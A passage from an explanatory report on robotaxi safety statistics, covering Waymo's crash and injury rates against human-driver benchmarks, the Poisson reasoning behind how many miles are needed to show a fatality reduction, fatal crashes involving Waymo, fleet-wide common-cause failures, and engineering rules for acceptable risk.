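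The rest of the gap comes mainly from the human benchmark. IIHS puts the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71, more than five times as high. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference is probably geographical. IIHS used the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars stayed roughly within San Francisco itself during those years. Waymo's benchmark gives the most weight to the streets where its taxis drive most. For its own cars, Waymo counts more injuries than IIHS does (0.67 per million miles against 0.31) because it includes any reported injury, however minor.

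The official mileage estimates may also have affected the result. The estimate for human driving in the San Francisco area jumped 29 percent in 2024, which Teoh and colleagues suspect was a data error or a change in reporting. Using the 2023 human rate would change the 35 percent to 43 percent.

Waymo's benchmark is better suited to estimating what would have happened if people had driven the same trips, because crash rates vary so much between neighbourhoods. But it depends on more modelling, and a small change in method can greatly change the result for a single city. Waymo's injury rate ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while its human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The differences between cities in Waymo's percentage reductions therefore come mostly from the benchmark, and the overall reduction is more trustworthy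 than the figure for any single city.

### Earlier studies and insurance claims

Waymo's researchers have also published their methods and results in scientific journals. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers the first 56.7 million driverless miles. It reports 79 percent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), with the largest reduction in crashes between vehicles at intersections. An earlier paper on 7.1 million miles reported 80 percent fewer. The reduction has stayed close to 80 percent as the mileage grew and the taxis moved into new cities.

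The 2025 paper and the IIHS study cover many of the same miles, and IIHS took Waymo's mileage from that paper. Their agreement is good evidence that Waymo did not get its result by choosing a convenient method. It is weaker evidence that the data are complete, since both studies used reports and mileage from Waymo.

Insurance claims are a partly separate check, because the people who were hit decide whether to file them. Swiss Re, a large insurer of other insurers, worked with Waymo to compare liability claims, in which someone outside the insured car asks the car's insurer to pay for damage or injury. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo's cars had 76 percent fewer property-damage claims than human drivers in the same areas, and no injury claims. A second study covered 25.3 million miles and found 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims.

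The second study also compared Waymo with human drivers in newer cars, from model years 2018 to 2021, because some of Waymo's advantage could come from modern safety features such as automatic emergency braking. Waymo had 86 percent fewer property-damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims than these drivers, almost the same reductions as in the comparison with drivers in general. Together, the two comparisons imply that people in newer cars had about 14 percent fewer property-damage claims and 20 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general, so newer cars explain only a small part of Waymo's advantage.

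Claims also partly reflect blame, since people usually claim against the driver they hold responsible. This may be why the reduction in claims is larger than the reduction in crashes, since the crash count includes crashes that other drivers caused. These studies, too, are not fully independent because Waymo was involved in them, and Waymo describes the second as still under peer review.

### Criticisms of the comparison

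**Waymo supplies both the crash reports and the mileage**, and it has an obvious interest in the result. But federal rules require it to report these crashes, NHTSA can investigate gaps, and Waymo publishes a list of the cases so that others can repeat the analysis. After feedback from two outsiders who used the list, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse, Waymo began to include crashes with injuries of unknown severity. It also added a crash in which a minibike slid into one of its cars after the rider had fallen off.

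The companies' written descriptions of crashes deserve more caution than the counts. The recorded points of contact showed that the self-driving car had hit the other party in 26 crashes, but Jang's language model identified only seven of these from the descriptions. Teoh and colleagues also relied on the descriptions to decide which car hit which. When Jang used the contact points instead, self-driving cars were still rear-ended about eight times as often as they rear-ended another car.

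Nobody outside Waymo can fully check its mileage, because no national rule requires companies to report it. But its injury rate would match the human benchmark only if Waymo had overstated its miles more than fivefold.

**Many of the cars are empty.** A driverless taxi often has nobody inside, for instance on its way to pick up a passenger, so fewer people can be hurt if it crashes. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 driverless crashes involved an empty car. Six of those 31 crashes led to a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes with passengers. If the empty cars' crashes had injured people as often as the others, there would have been about 29 injury crashes instead of 21. An increase of that size would lower Waymo's overall injury reduction from 82 percent to about 75 percent.

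Jang found a similar pattern across all operators. Among fairly severe crashes, 28 percent of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66 percent of those involving human drivers. Empty cars accounted for about 42 percent of that gap.

Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is also 82 percent. This is a good answer, because fewer airbag crashes mean fewer forceful collisions, not just fewer people to hurt. Society benefits from the injuries avoided when cars are empty, but this does not make the ride safer for a passenger.

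**None of Waymo's cities in this record gets much snow**, so the result may not hold in a snowy city. The comparison is still fair in this respect because the human benchmark comes from the same places. But when a company stops its taxis in bad weather, as Waymo did in Atlanta because of floods, the comparison favors the taxis, because the human benchmark covers the whole year, including those days. Time of day could bias the comparison against the taxis. Human drivers crash more often late at night, and 41 percent of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of human crashes. If the taxis' share is higher because they do more of their driving at night, a benchmark adjusted for time of day would be higher. Waymo cannot make that adjustment because the official mileage figures are annual averages.

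Waymo and IIHS both left freeways out of the human benchmark, so the comparison is fair for surface streets but gives no direct evidence about driving at freeway speeds. Freeways accounted for 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the areas IIHS studied. Waymo says it will report on freeways separately once it has driven enough miles on them.

**People help the cars remotely.** When a Waymo taxi meets a confusing situation, it can request information from a person in a remote centre. Waymo says that the car still does the driving, and that an outside audit found its remote assistance in line with industry practice. The crash rate therefore describes the cars and their remote helpers together. That is the right measure of the service as it runs today, but it would be a less reliable guide if Waymo later relied on far fewer helpers per car.

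### Other companies

Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*. The other companies in the United States must report their crashes, but IIHS could not calculate their crash rates without their mileage.

Cruise, owned by General Motors, stopped driverless operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes serious enough to report. They judged that the Cruise car was or may have been the main contributor in 22 percent of these, compared with 16 percent for Waymo, but there were too few crashes to support a firm conclusion. Some of Cruise's mileage is available from California regulators. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless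 Automated Driving Systems*, had records of about 750,000 driverless Cruise miles, less than a third of one percent of Waymo's current total.

Amazon's Zoox had 10 police-reportable crashes in the IIHS study. At least nine happened with a human driver on board, so we can learn almost nothing from them about how Zoox's cars perform without one.

Tesla started a robotaxi pilot in Austin in June 2025 with a safety driver in the passenger seat, according to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026). Remote staff could also watch the cars and possibly intervene. Any crash rate from that phase would therefore reflect the people as well as the software. The same is true of a rate based on the much larger number of miles that Tesla owners have driven with its driver assistance. Waymo's results cannot substitute for Tesla's either, because Tesla's robotaxis use only cameras, while Waymo's also use radar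 and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

Chinese companies such as Baidu and Pony.ai run driverless taxis in China, where American reporting rules do not apply. A fair comparison would also need crash data for human drivers in China, because traffic and crash reporting differ between the two countries.

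## How many miles are needed to know the fatality rate?

Waymo's cars have driven far enough to show that they injure far fewer people than human drivers do, but not yet far enough to show whether they kill fewer. Deaths are the hardest outcome to compare because they are so rare. At the American rate for 2025, there is about one death for every 90 million miles driven. The distance a fleet must drive to show a reduction in deaths depends mainly on how much safer its cars are than human drivers. About 600 million miles would probably be enough to confirm an 80 percent reduction, while a 20 percent reduction would take about 13 billion.

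### Driving without a death

Statisticians usually model rare events as a Poisson process, in which events happen at random, independently of one another and at a constant average rate. If a fleet has λ deaths per mile and drives M miles, it can expect λM deaths, and the probability of exactly k deaths is

P(k) = e^(−λM) × (λM)^k / k!

The probability of no deaths is therefore e^(−λM), which shrinks as the miles add up. Suppose a company whose cars have killed nobody wants to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they are less deadly than human drivers. The cars must have driven so far that a fleet with the human death rate would have had only a 5 percent chance of a clean record:

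e^(−λM) = 0.05, so M = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3.0 / λ

At 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, the requirement is 272 million miles with no deaths, or three times the average distance between deaths. It rises to 431 million miles if there is one death and 572 million if there are two.

A fleet with a true death rate 80 percent below the human rate still has a 45 percent chance of failing this test by having at least one death in 272 million miles.

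### Showing an improvement

A company can plan for this by setting two probabilities in advance. With 95 percent confidence, a fleet no safer than human drivers would pass the test only 5 percent of the time. With 80 percent power, a fleet with the hoped-for improvement would pass 80 percent of the time.

Over M miles, human drivers would cause λM deaths on average. The standard deviation of that number is √(λM), because the variance of a Poisson count equals its mean. If the fleet lowers the death rate by a fraction r, its average is (1−r)λM and its standard deviation is √((1−r)λM). For large numbers, both distributions look like a normal (bell-shaped) curve. The pass mark then lies 1.645 standard deviations below the human average, and the fleet's average has to lie another 0.842 of its own standard deviations below the pass mark. The gap between the two averages is rλM, so

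rλM = 1.645√(λM) + 0.842√((1−r)λM)

M = (1.645 + 0.842√(1−r))² / (r²λ)

The last column below uses Waymo's current pace of about 200 million miles a year. According to Waymo (2026), the company had driven a little over 220 million miles by the end of March 2026. It drove about 50 million more in the next three months.

| True reduction in deaths | Miles needed | Deaths expected at the human rate | Deaths expected from the fleet | Years at Waymo's pace |
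|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54 billion | 597 | 537 | 270 |
| 20% | 13 billion | 144 | 115 | 65 |
| 50% | 1.8 billion | 20 | 10 | 9 |
| 80% | 0.58 billion | 6.4 | 1.3 | 3 |

Because r is squared, halving the improvement roughly quadruples the required distance. A stricter test, which also allows for the fleet being worse than human drivers, would raise the 13 billion miles to about 17 billion and the 0.58 billion to 0.78 billion.

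The normal curve is a good approximation when there are more than a hundred deaths, as in the 20 percent case, where an exact Poisson calculation gives 12.8 billion miles. It is a poor one in the 80 percent case, where the expected number of deaths is only 1.3, because it allows fractional and negative deaths. The exact answer there, 572 million miles, still happens to be very close to the approximation. Over that distance, the fleet would pass with two deaths or fewer but fail with three, because a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have three or fewer about 13 percent of the time.

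Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, popularized this kind of calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Using a slightly lower rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they calculated that 275 million miles without a death would be needed, or about 11 billion miles to demonstrate a 20 percent improvement. Their 11 billion is lower than the 13 billion above mainly because they used the fleet's smaller standard deviation in both terms, an approximation that gives 11.3 billion. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover the first distance and about 500 years to cover the second. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the public started using the cars.

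Eight years later, the engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen still thought the first target was far off. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), they noted that robotaxi companies were claiming one to three million miles each and might need a hundred times more to learn anything meaningful about deaths. Waymo has now driven that far, but it did so with paying passengers, so Kalra and Paddock were right that the evidence would come after the cars were in use.

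### Fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver, almost exactly the distance in the first calculation. But the formula for a fleet without deaths no longer applies, because public reports describe at least three fatal crashes that involved a driverless Waymo, two of them before the end of June.

The first happened in San Francisco in January 2025. A speeding driver ran into a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and a passenger in another car died. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car.

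In September 2025, a motorcycle hit the back of a Waymo in Tempe, Arizona. The Waymo was slowing to turn into a parking lot and let a pedestrian cross the entrance, according to Platform Aeronaut's copy of the company's federal report, *NHTSA SGO crash report*. The rider fell into the road. Less than a second later, another vehicle hit the rider and drove away, according to a Waymo spokesperson quoted in Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025).

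The third crash happened in Dallas on 7 August 2026. A human driver hit a man crossing the street outside a crosswalk and pushed him into an oncoming Waymo, according to FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*. He died in hospital. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) cites Waymo and the police as saying that the Waymo was empty and had slowed down.

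A crash in Phoenix on 16 November 2026 may become a fourth case. An oncoming car hit a stopped Waymo and pushed it into a second Waymo. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis* reports that the driver of the oncoming car was in critical condition. If that driver died, the crash would add two cars to the count of Waymos involved in fatal crashes.

The matching national figure for a fleet is 1.69 drivers in a fatal crash per 100 million miles in 2024. At that rate, human drivers would have been in 4.6 fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles, compared with Waymo's two. But a fleet exactly as safe as the average driver would have two or fewer about one time in six. Waymo's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 95 percent below the national rate to 58 percent above it. Waymo says it has not driven enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.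 If its cars had no more fatal crashes after Dallas, the fleet would need a total of 459 million miles to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate is below the national one. It would reach that total around the middle of 2027.

Waymo's record looks better if only the crashes that its cars started count, because other road users apparently started all three fatal crashes. At the 2025 rate, human drivers have about 1.02 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. If one driver were to blame for each, human drivers would be expected to start about 2.8 in the distance that Waymo had driven by June, with a 6 percent chance of starting none. This is weak evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer fatal crashes than the average driver, and it just misses the usual 5 percent standard. The evidence is weaker still because pedestrians and cyclists start some fatal crashes, so the expected number for human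 drivers should be below 2.8. The accounts of who did what also come partly from Waymo.

Counting only crashes in which something touched the self-driving car can miss some of the harm the car contributes to. Waymo counts this way to match police records of human crashes. In October 2025, one of its cars took a wrong route onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in the right lane, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. An SUV tried to go around it and collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. The two passengers who reported injuries had only back pain, but Waymo's comparison would have left out their deaths if they had died.

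### Which human death rate to use

The national rate is a poor benchmark for a city taxi, partly because death rates vary by type of road. Koopman and Widen cite figures from Pennsylvania, where the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the safest, the state's turnpike. That difference is larger than most of the improvements in the table above. City traffic is slower, which makes collisions easier to survive, but cities also have many more pedestrians. The human death rate on the streets where Waymo operates could therefore be higher or lower than the national rate of 1.10.

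The required distance is inversely proportional to the human fatality rate used as the benchmark, so it is longer where human drivers are safer. If the local rate were half the national one, every distance in the table would double. At the British rate of 0.47, a fleet would need about 640 million miles without a death.

Waymo advises against using a national average as the benchmark. Its researchers have published local benchmarks for involvement in fatal crashes, based on police records for the places where it operates. The company has not yet published its own results against them, but says it will once its cars have driven enough miles to detect a difference. Publishing the benchmark and method first is good practice because it makes it harder to choose a flattering comparison later.

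A city's total road deaths are no substitute for such a benchmark. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026) notes that San Francisco had 26 road deaths in 2023 and 27 in 2025, despite Waymo's expansion there, but that the increase is statistically insignificant. If the city averages 26 deaths a year, chance alone could easily produce between 16 and 36 in a given year. Even if Waymo did a tenth of the city's driving and its cars were never in a fatal crash, they would prevent only about three deaths a year. The city's figures are therefore consistent with a large benefit per mile, no benefit, or some harm.

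### Serious injuries, replays and near misses

Deaths are too rare to provide enough data, so researchers look for evidence that builds up faster. The closest substitute is the number of serious-injury crashes, which Waymo puts at 95 percent below its local benchmark. If serious crashes were as likely to be fatal for Waymo's cars as for human drivers, Waymo's fatal crashes would also be 95 percent below the benchmark.

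The share of serious crashes that are fatal may not be the same for Waymo as for human drivers. Human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles on Waymo's streets. If their rate of fatal crashes there matched the national rate, about one in twelve of those serious crashes would be fatal. Waymo had three serious crashes up to June 2026, and the fatal ones in San Francisco and Tempe are probably two of them. Three crashes is a tiny sample, but if the true share were one in twelve, two of the three would be fatal only about 2 percent of the time. A plausible reason for the difference is that a car that avoids nearly every crash it can is left with those that other people cause, often at high speed. Judged by deaths alone, Waymo's reduction is 56 percent rather than 95 percent, with the enormous uncertainty already described.

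It would still be hard for such a car to kill more people than human drivers do. With 95 percent fewer serious crashes, each one would have to be about 19 times as likely to be fatal. That is impossible if one in twelve of human drivers' serious crashes is fatal, because even if every crash killed someone, the rate would be only 12 times as high. With an 85 percent reduction, the low end of what Waymo's figures support, each crash would have to be about seven times as likely to be fatal, which is possible.

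A second method is to replay human crashes in a simulator. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. If the two roles were equally common, this would imply 91 percent fewer fatal crashes. The results fit the real record, in which Waymo's cars had the responding role each time. But a replay covers only situations in which human drivers had fatal crashes, so it cannot reveal new kinds of crashes that a machine might cause, for example by stopping on a freeway. Waymo also ran the study itself, and the result depends on how well the simulation reproduces what the sensors would have detected.

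Simulators can also test situations that have not yet killed anyone. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, describe how to turn such tests into an estimate of risk:

risk = sum over all scenarios of (how often the scenario occurs × probability of a crash × severity of the crash)

Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van once every 100,000 miles, the car hits the child in one of 10,000 simulated cases, and 5 percent of those collisions are fatal. This scenario then adds 0.005 deaths per 100 million miles. The method can estimate very low death rates without waiting for deaths to occur, but a scenario missing from the list adds nothing to the total, however deadly it is. Uber's designers did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and a list of scenarios with the same gap would have made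 their car look safer than it was.

Near misses are the most plentiful evidence. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) analyses in detail an example from ISO 21448, in which a car with automatic emergency braking may brake needlessly no more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. This limit is cautious, because most needless braking hurts nobody. Engineers can check it over a much shorter distance than a limit on deaths.

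But nobody knows how many near misses of each kind lead to one death, and the number may differ between machines and people. Most human near misses also go unrecorded, so there is little to compare the cars' near misses with. Some dangerous events would not register as near misses for the car at all. For example, Understanding AI reports a passenger's account of a Waymo in Miami that stopped diagonally across a highway on-ramp in March 2026 and stayed there for 45 minutes while other drivers swerved around it.

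Betschinske and colleagues reviewed many ways to reduce road testing and found that none could fully replace it. This conclusion is more credible because Continental, a car parts supplier that would benefit from less testing, funded the work. The substitutes are more convincing together than separately. Waymo's serious-injury data and replays both point towards fewer deaths, and because their weaknesses differ, together they make it likely that Waymo's cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do. They don't establish by how much.

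### Whether old miles count after an update

All these calculations require that fatal events happen one at a time, at a constant average rate per mile, and independently of one another. The first condition is nearly true for human drivers, whose fatal crashes kill 1.08 people on average. With self-driving fleets, the average rate can change and fatal events can be linked to one another.

The fatality rate changes as companies update the software. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions. It argues that splitting them by version would leave too few miles in each group, and that researchers studying features such as automatic emergency braking routinely pool even different manufacturers' systems. Koopman and Widen regard combining miles across upgrades as an unsolved problem.

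If the mile count restarted at zero after every software update, the fatality rate would be impossible to learn. At Waymo's present pace, a version used for a month would cover about 17 million miles. Even if that version had twice the human death rate, there would be a 69 percent chance that nobody died that month. Pooling the miles from all versions would make a dangerous update hard to detect. If a fleet with 271 million miles switched to a version twice as deadly as the old one, its pooled death rate would be only 6 percent higher after a month.

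How much the old miles should count therefore depends on what has changed. A correction for one type of junction leaves most of the driving unchanged, so nearly all the earlier evidence still applies. A car with new sensors, or with a retrained system that controls every manoeuvre, is more like a new driver, so its earlier miles count for less. Types of crash that are more common than fatal ones can help show how much the driving has changed. Waymo's rate of airbag crashes has roughly halved since its first 71 million miles, so its older miles probably make the present cars look worse than they are. The fleet currently has about four airbag crashes a month, and a doubling of the rate would become clear within two or three months. A fault that made only the rarest emergencies more dangerous could still go unnoticed.

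Op den Camp and de Gelder describe a further safeguard in the assessment method that a United Nations working party is developing. Authorities would keep monitoring the cars after approval, including after over-the-air software updates. The aim is to give an early warning when a car's responses differ from those expected of the version that passed the tests.

A company can add up its miles from several cities, even if their fatality rates differ, as long as it adjusts the human benchmark to the same mix of streets. This works because the total number of deaths follows a Poisson distribution if each city's deaths do. But the total describes only the places where the cars have already driven, so the fatality rate in a new city may be different.

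### When many cars fail at once

The most serious problem is that crashes of self-driving cars may not be independent. Because the cars share software or infrastructure, one fault can affect many of them at once, which is called a common-cause failure. Koopman and Widen give as examples a defective update, an overloaded mobile network and a power cut that switches off a city's traffic lights. In a power cut, hundreds of cars could meet an unfamiliar situation in the same minute, and they might all ask the same remote centre for help. Human crashes are not perfectly independent either, since sudden ice can cause dozens in one morning, but human drivers do not share software that could make them all repeat the same mistake.

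Something like this happened in Wuhan in April 2026. According to Understanding AI, robotaxis from Apollo Go, Baidu's taxi service, stopped all over the city, some on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. Two months earlier, the service had announced more than 118 million driverless miles, so a long record had not ruled out a failure of this kind.

A record with no deaths is much less informative if deaths come in clusters. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a fleet has the human death rate of 1.10 per 100 million miles, but all its deaths come from rare failures that kill 20 people each. Such a failure would happen about once every 1.8 billion miles. The fleet would have an 86 percent chance of driving 272 million miles without a death, compared with 5 percent if the deaths happened one at a time. Reaching 95 percent confidence would take about 5.4 billion miles without a death,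 20 times as many. As a fleet grows, a single failure can involve more cars, so the clusters may get larger.

No realistic amount of driving can measure the risk from faults shared across a fleet well, and an attacker could also trigger such a failure on purpose. Engineers have to look for shared faults directly, for example by testing how the cars and the remote centre respond when every traffic light in a district goes dark. They can also limit the damage by sending each update to a small part of the fleet first and keeping the previous version ready to restore.

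## Which human driver, and which safety rule, should set the bar?

The calculations so far use the average human driver as the benchmark, which includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The rules that a United Nations forum adopted in June 2026 use a stricter benchmark, the careful and competent driver, but nobody has expressed that standard as a crash rate. Engineers also have several rules for deciding how much risk is acceptable, and these can give conflicting results for the same car. A self-driving fleet that cut American road deaths by 80 percent would easily pass one of them but have twice the risk that another allows.

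### From the average driver to the expert

| Human driver | Data needed | Crash rate compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all drivers | Police records and mileage estimates | The same |
| Sober, rested, attentive and cautious driver | Recordings of ordinary driving as well as crashes | About 33 percent lower |
| Careful and competent driver | An agreed list of behaviours, or a simulated driver | Unknown |
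| Expert, such as a driving examiner | Expert assessments, or long records of individual drivers | Unknown |

The average human driver's crash rate is the easiest benchmark to calculate, and the right one for estimating how many lives self-driving cars would save if they replaced all kinds of drivers equally. But it is a weak standard of conduct. No taxi company could defend a driver who had been drinking by saying that other drivers are worse, and Goodall points out that a car with the average crash rate is, statistically, "somewhere between drunk and sober".

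Measuring the attentive driver takes more than crash records. Nobody can tell how dangerous distraction is without knowing how often people drive distracted and arrive safely. Goodall therefore used the study that recorded American drivers in their own cars, in which analysts had classified 905 crashes and 19,732 short samples of ordinary driving. The driver was sober, rested, attentive and cautious in 12.3 percent of the crashes. Goodall calculated that people drove this way about 18.7 percent of the time. If it made no difference to safety, the two shares would be equal. Instead,

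average crash rate / attentive driver's crash rate = 18.7 / 12.3 ≈ 1.5

The average was 20.2 crashes per million miles, so the attentive driver has about 13.5, or 33 percent fewer.

Nearly all of that reduction comes from attention. Leaving out only drunk driving lowers the crash rate by less than 1 percent. But drunk drivers were involved in 30 percent of deaths in 2024. Without those deaths, the fatality rate would have been about 0.83 per 100 million miles instead of 1.19, assuming drunk people drive only a small share of the miles. The rate for sober drivers must be somewhat higher than 0.83, since drunk drivers hit them too. Even so, a car 20 percent safer than average, with a rate of 0.95, might be no safer than a sober driver.

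Waymo's cars compare well with the attentive driver. If attentive drivers in its cities also have a third fewer crashes than average, the benchmark for injury crashes falls from 3.77 to about 2.5 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction falls from 82 to 73 percent. For serious injuries, the reduction would be 92 percent instead of 95. But if another company's cars crashed 30 percent less often than the average driver, they would still crash slightly more often than the attentive driver.

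The careful and competent driver is a legal benchmark under which good driving in one situation can't make up for bad driving in another, whereas it can with a crash rate. A car that hits a cyclist whom any attentive person would have seen falls short of this benchmark, even if it has 80 percent fewer crashes overall.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the simulated driver Waymo uses to apply this idea. It is a computer model of an unimpaired person who always has their eyes on the conflict, meaning the developing danger. The model's reaction times and evasive manoeuvres come from data on human drivers. Waymo collects situations in which another road user does something surprising, such as running a red light, and simulates how its software and the model would each respond. It groups the situations by type of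 conflict and road user. In these groups, the software must do at least as well as the model at avoiding collisions and serious injuries.

The software does not have to do better than the modeled human driver in every case. Waymo runs the model three times, once braking, once swerving left and once swerving right, and keeps the best result. A real driver would have to choose without knowing how each option would turn out.

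No real driver matches the model, because everyone sometimes looks away to adjust the controls or reach for something. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, replacing the driver who had to respond with the model reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 percent. This figure isn't directly comparable with Waymo's result in the same role, because that result measures the share of crashes its software avoided, which was 82 percent.

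The model is a demanding benchmark for emergencies that other people cause. The test does not cover emergencies that the car itself causes, and Waymo examines sensor failures separately. The test also doesn't weight situations by how often they occur on the road, so passing it doesn't provide a precise measure of the crash rate. Waymo designed the model, chose the situations and scored the results itself.

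The legal phrase "careful and competent driver" can also mean an expert driver. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining it as someone good enough to enter the training programme for Dutch driving examiners, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a British consultation document. That is a much higher bar than an ordinary attentive driver. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe one way to quantify it, in which expert assessors judge how well people drive and researchers work out which behaviour the assessors accept. A trial of the method covers only how closely a car follows another on a highway, and extending it to every situation and every country's driving habits would take much more work.

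Goodall notes that many people never crash in their lives, so if the expert were defined by crash rate, for example as the safest 1 percent of drivers, a self-driving car might not be allowed to crash at all. The recording study, with 1,148 crashes among 3,546 people, is also too small to rank individual drivers.

Professional drivers are easier to measure as a group, and Goodall considers buses the best comparison among other forms of transport. Between 2008 and 2017, American bus passengers died, per mile, at about a twentieth of the rate of people in cars. But much of that protection comes from the size of the bus, and buses killed about twice as many people outside the vehicle per mile as cars did. These rates reflect the vehicle and its routes as well as the driver's skill.

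### When better brakes hide worse driving

Crash rates measure a driver and a car together, so a safer car can make a bad driver look good. Koopman and Widen give an example in which self-driving cars have 10 percent fewer deaths than human-driven ones. The improvement comes entirely from automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack, and the computer drives worse than a person would in the same car. They call this a risk subsidy because the benefit of automatic braking offsets the harm from worse driving.

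Suppose that human drivers cause 100 deaths over some distance in ordinary cars, and would cause 80 in cars with better brakes. If self-driving cars with the better brakes cause 90, their maker can truthfully advertise a 10 percent improvement. But the self-driving cars cause 12.5 percent more deaths than human drivers would with the same brakes.

Both comparisons are correct, and which one to use depends on the decision. A passenger who gives up an old car for a driverless taxi is safer by the first comparison, but a government that could require better brakes on every new car should use the second.

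The direct test for a risk subsidy is to compare the same cars with the automation on and off. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) made this comparison for Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 driver-assistance system, using the company's reports from July 2018 to March 2021. Tesla's figures showed 43 percent fewer crashes per mile with Autopilot than without it. Active safety features such as automatic emergency braking were on in both cases, so they could not explain the difference.

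The type of road explained most of it. About 93 percent of the Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 mph, which Goodall treated as freeways, compared with 30 percent of the miles that people drove without it. In the recording study, drivers crashed 2.01 times as often per mile on other roads as on freeways. If p is the share of miles on freeways, Goodall's adjustment to the national mix of 28 percent freeway driving comes to

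adjusted rate = reported rate × (0.28 + 0.72 × 2.01) / (p + (1 − p) × 2.01)

For the first quarter of 2021, this adjustment raises the crash rate with Autopilot from 23.9 to 38.6 per 100 million miles, but the rate without it only from 48.8 to 49.5. The reduction with Autopilot therefore shrinks from 51 to 22 percent. Over all eleven quarters, the adjusted reduction averages 10 percent, and in two of them the adjusted crash rate was higher with Autopilot on. Even the 10 percent may overstate the reduction, because drivers often switch Autopilot off before they change lanes or leave a freeway, which is when driving is riskier.

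Koopman and Widen mistakenly cite Goodall's study as finding 11 percent more crashes with the automation on. The 11 percent is a correction for the age of Tesla's owners, few of whom are in the youngest group, which crashes most. It raises the crash rates both with and without Autopilot. The study is therefore not evidence of an actual risk subsidy, although it does show how easily a company's figures can make automation look safer than it is when people use it on safer roads. Tesla revised its past reports in January 2022, as Goodall's *A Note on Tesla’s Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) describes, so the 10 percent applies only to the figures the company first published.

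Waymo has no comparable record of people driving its taxis, but Swiss Re's comparison with newer cars suggests that better brakes explain little of Waymo's safety advantage.

### The rules engineers use

Even with an agreed human benchmark, a regulator has to decide how much safer than that driver a car must be, or whether to use a limit that does not depend on human drivers. The first four rules in this table are those that Betschinske and colleagues list as options for setting the limit under ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise without a malfunction. The fifth, absence of unreasonable risk, is how the engineering standards define safety.

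| Rule | Condition | Verdict on a fleet that drives every American mile with 80 percent fewer deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Total harm < harm from human driving | Passes |
| Globally at least as good | Risk ≤ risk of comparable existing systems | Passes against human drivers, but fails against a safer self-driving fleet |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | Risk of death ≤ 1 in 100,000 per person per year | Fails, at about 2.2 in 100,000 |
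| As low as reasonably practicable | Makers have taken every safety measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to its benefit | Depends on which improvements remain |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | No hazard remains that society would judge unacceptable | Depends on how the remaining deaths happen |

**Positive risk balance** comes from an ethics commission on automated driving that reported to the German transport ministry in 2017. The commission's second rule, which Koopman and Widen quote, allows automated systems to be licensed only if they promise "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". Its third rule accepts the risks that technology cannot remove, as long as the balance is positive. German carmakers in particular have adopted positive risk balance as their guide.

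The rule needs a way to add up different harms. If a self-driving car causes fewer deaths but twice as many disabling injuries, whether it passes depends on how many of those injuries count as much as one death. The rule must also specify which human-driven car to use for comparison. Op den Camp and de Gelder choose a state-of-the-art human-driven vehicle, which would prevent a risk subsidy from passing.

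The German commission's rule has no safety margin, so any improvement over human drivers satisfies it. An example in ISO 21448 adds a margin by dividing the miles people drive by the number of harmful events and multiplying the result by a safety factor. Americans drove about 91 million miles per traffic death in 2025, so with a safety factor of 2, a self-driving fleet would have to average about 180 million miles per death.

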